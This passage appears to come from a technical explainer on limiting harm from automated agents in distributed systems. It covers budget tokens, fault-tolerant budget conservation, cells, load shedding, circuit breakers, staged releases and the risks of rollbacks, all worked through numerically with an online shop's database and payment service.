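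Dividing the rights in advance is unavoidable if agents have to keep working while they can't communicate. Zhu and Wang (2026) prove this in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, with an argument like the one about rings and chains. Suppose one unit of budget is left and two agents are cut off from each other. Neither can tell whether the other has spent the unit. If both are allowed to spend it, they can spend two units between them, and if only one is allowed to, the unit has already been assigned to that agent.

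### One token for three database copies

The shop's database has three copies and needs two of them running, so only one copy can be stopped at a time. The system can represent the right to stop a copy as a single token. An agent must hold the token to stop a copy and must keep it until that copy is running again. If two agents see three running copies, only one can have the token, so the other has to wait.

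The token controls agents but not accidents. If copy 3 crashes while an agent is updating copy 1, only copy 2 is left. To allow for this, the number of tokens should be

copies − copies needed − crashes to allow for.

With three copies and one possible crash, there are 3 − 2 − 1 = 0 tokens, so no agent may stop a copy. The shop needs a fourth copy to do maintenance safely.

Lost messages create another problem. Zhu and Wang describe two agents that share a budget of two payments, one each. Agent B makes its payment. Agent A sends its own, but the reply gets lost. After a while the system assumes A has failed and gives A's budget to B, which makes another payment. Then A's payment goes through, so the agents have made three payments on a budget of two.

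Their solution is to keep the budget reserved until there is proof that the payment succeeded or can no longer happen. Waiting a certain time is not proof. At every moment, the accounts must satisfy

available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = issued.

If nobody can establish what happened, the system never uses the unit again. The same rule applies to the database token. If an agent stops responding after sending a command to stop copy 1, that command may still arrive. Before issuing a new token, the system therefore has to make the database reject commands that carry the old token's number, and then confirm that copy 1 is running.

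Zhu and Wang also warn against counting a budget twice when combining agents' work. If two agents pass a reviewer references to the same budget of 10 calls, the reviewer has 10 calls, not 20. They proved that their design stays within the budget, tested it by crashing programs at awkward moments, and confirmed that their tests detect a version that gives refunds after a timeout. They haven't tried it in a live business. The design depends on every payment passing through a gateway that enforces the rules, and on knowing an action's maximum cost beforehand.

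Budgets work for harms that come from a total. They can also prevent some forbidden combinations. For example, if no team may both read customer records and send email outside the company, each team could get a single token that allows either action. But an agent that has read the records still knows them, so its team must never reuse the token to send email. No budget would stop an agent from displaying prices in the wrong currency.

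### Cells, load shedding and circuit breakers

Software engineers can limit how far a failure spreads by running several complete copies of a system, called cells, each with its own customers. If the shop has ten equal cells that share nothing, a failure in one cell can reach at most a tenth of the shop's customers. If an action changes only one of these cells, a safeguard only has to examine that cell.

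As with budgets, the drawback is that spare capacity can't move to where it is needed. Suppose each cell can handle 100 requests a second and normally receives 80. If one cell gets 30 more, it is overloaded, even though the other nine have a total of 180 to spare. Letting customers move between cells would solve this but reconnect the cells. If each cell were handling 92 requests a second when one failed, sharing out its customers would give the other nine about 102 each and overload them all.

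Cells often still share a component, such as the program that directs customers to them or the system that supplies their addresses. In the AWS disruption of October 2025, the three programs that updated addresses ran independently in separate locations, but all changed the same records.

Within a cell, a service can protect itself with quotas and load shedding. A quota limits how many requests each client may send. If the payment service itself limits checkout to 50 requests a second, the limit holds even if an agent has broken checkout's code. Load shedding means refusing requests beyond what the service can handle. Without it, if the payment service receives 180 requests a second and can answer 100, its queue grows by 80 every second, and after ten seconds a new request waits eight seconds. Refusing the excess immediately keeps responses fast, but some customers can't pay.

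Refusing requests also takes work. If refusing a request takes a tenth of the work of answering one, the payment service can answer 91 of the 180. At 1,000 requests a second, refusing them would use all of its capacity, and it would answer none. Clients therefore also have to send fewer requests when a service is overloaded.

A circuit breaker does this on the client's side. It counts failed calls to a service and stops calling once there are too many. After a pause, it allows a few test calls, and it resumes normal traffic if they succeed. This can end a retry storm, because the service gets time to clear its queue.

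However, a circuit breaker can push load onto other servers, as a load balancer does when it stops using slow ones. Suppose a payment service runs as five copies, each of which receives 20 requests a second and can handle up to 25. If the breaker for one copy opens and its traffic goes to the others, each of the four now receives 25, which leaves no margin. If another copy slows down and its breaker opens too, the remaining three receive about 33 each and fail.

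The token from the database example can prevent this. If a breaker must hold the only token to exclude a copy, at least four of the five copies stay in use. A second slow copy then keeps receiving requests, and some of them fail, but this is better than losing all five. Alternatively, the breaker can refuse the excluded copy's share of requests instead of redirecting it. Some customers then get an error, but the load on the other copies doesn't rise.

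### Limiting how fast a system changes

The designs so far limit where harm can spread. Operators can also limit how many changes happen at once and how much of the system each one reaches.

The simplest rule allows one change at a time, followed by a settling period before the next. This prevents two agents from acting on the same outdated reading, as long as each check happens after the previous change has settled. It also makes the change that caused a problem easier to find. But it is slow. At half an hour per change, installing 1,400 fixes (about as many as Microsoft's October 2026 update contained) would take 29 days, during which some of the flaws would remain open to attackers.

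The rule doesn't stop changes from interfering once both are in place. If two patches are incompatible, installing them half an hour apart only delays the failure. A settling period also misses harm that takes longer to appear, such as a memory leak that brings down the payment service overnight.

In a staged release, an operator applies a change to a small part of the system, measures the results, and extends the change if nothing has gone wrong. The measurements should cover the system-wide property. For the shop, that means counting completed purchases and parcels in vans, not just checking whether the changed service is running. A count of parcels would reveal the missed van booking even if no one had recorded that delivery depends on payment, but the stage would have to include noon.

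Small harms take a long time to detect in a small rollout stage. Suppose 2% of purchases normally fail, and a change raises this to 3%. At the usual 5% significance level, an operator needs about 1,700 purchases under the new version to have an 80% chance of noticing the increase. If the shop handles 10,000 purchases an hour and sends 1% of them through the new version, collecting that many takes 17 hours.

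Some harms don't appear in a small stage at all. Suppose the database is 80% busy, and a new version of checkout makes each purchase use 40% more of its capacity. If a share s of purchases uses the new version, the database's load is

80% × (1 + 0.4s).

Database load is 83% of capacity when a tenth of purchases use the new version and 96% when half do. It passes 100% when that share, s, reaches 62.5%. An operator who counts only failed purchases may see nothing wrong until then, but one who also measures database load can calculate from the first tenth that a full release would need 112% of capacity. Measuring load still wouldn't reveal a retry storm that starts only after a fault, unless the operator causes such a fault during the test.

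A staged release reduces the number of customers harmed, and a quick reversal shortens the harm, but neither prevents the first harm. For some actions the first harm is also permanent. For example, nobody can make a recipient forget a confidential email. Zhu and Wang regard compensating for payments, messages, disclosures and physical actions as weaker than preventing them.

Undoing a change is also an action and needs its own check. Suppose one agent raises payment's capacity from 100 to 200 requests a second. A second agent then raises checkout's limit from 50 to 150, which is safe because orders, payment's only other client, sends at most 50. If the first agent now reverses its change, payment can handle only 100 requests a second, but its clients may send 200. The reversal was safe until checkout's limit was raised, so a safeguard that approves it because the original change was rated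 easy to undo would let checkout and orders overload payment.
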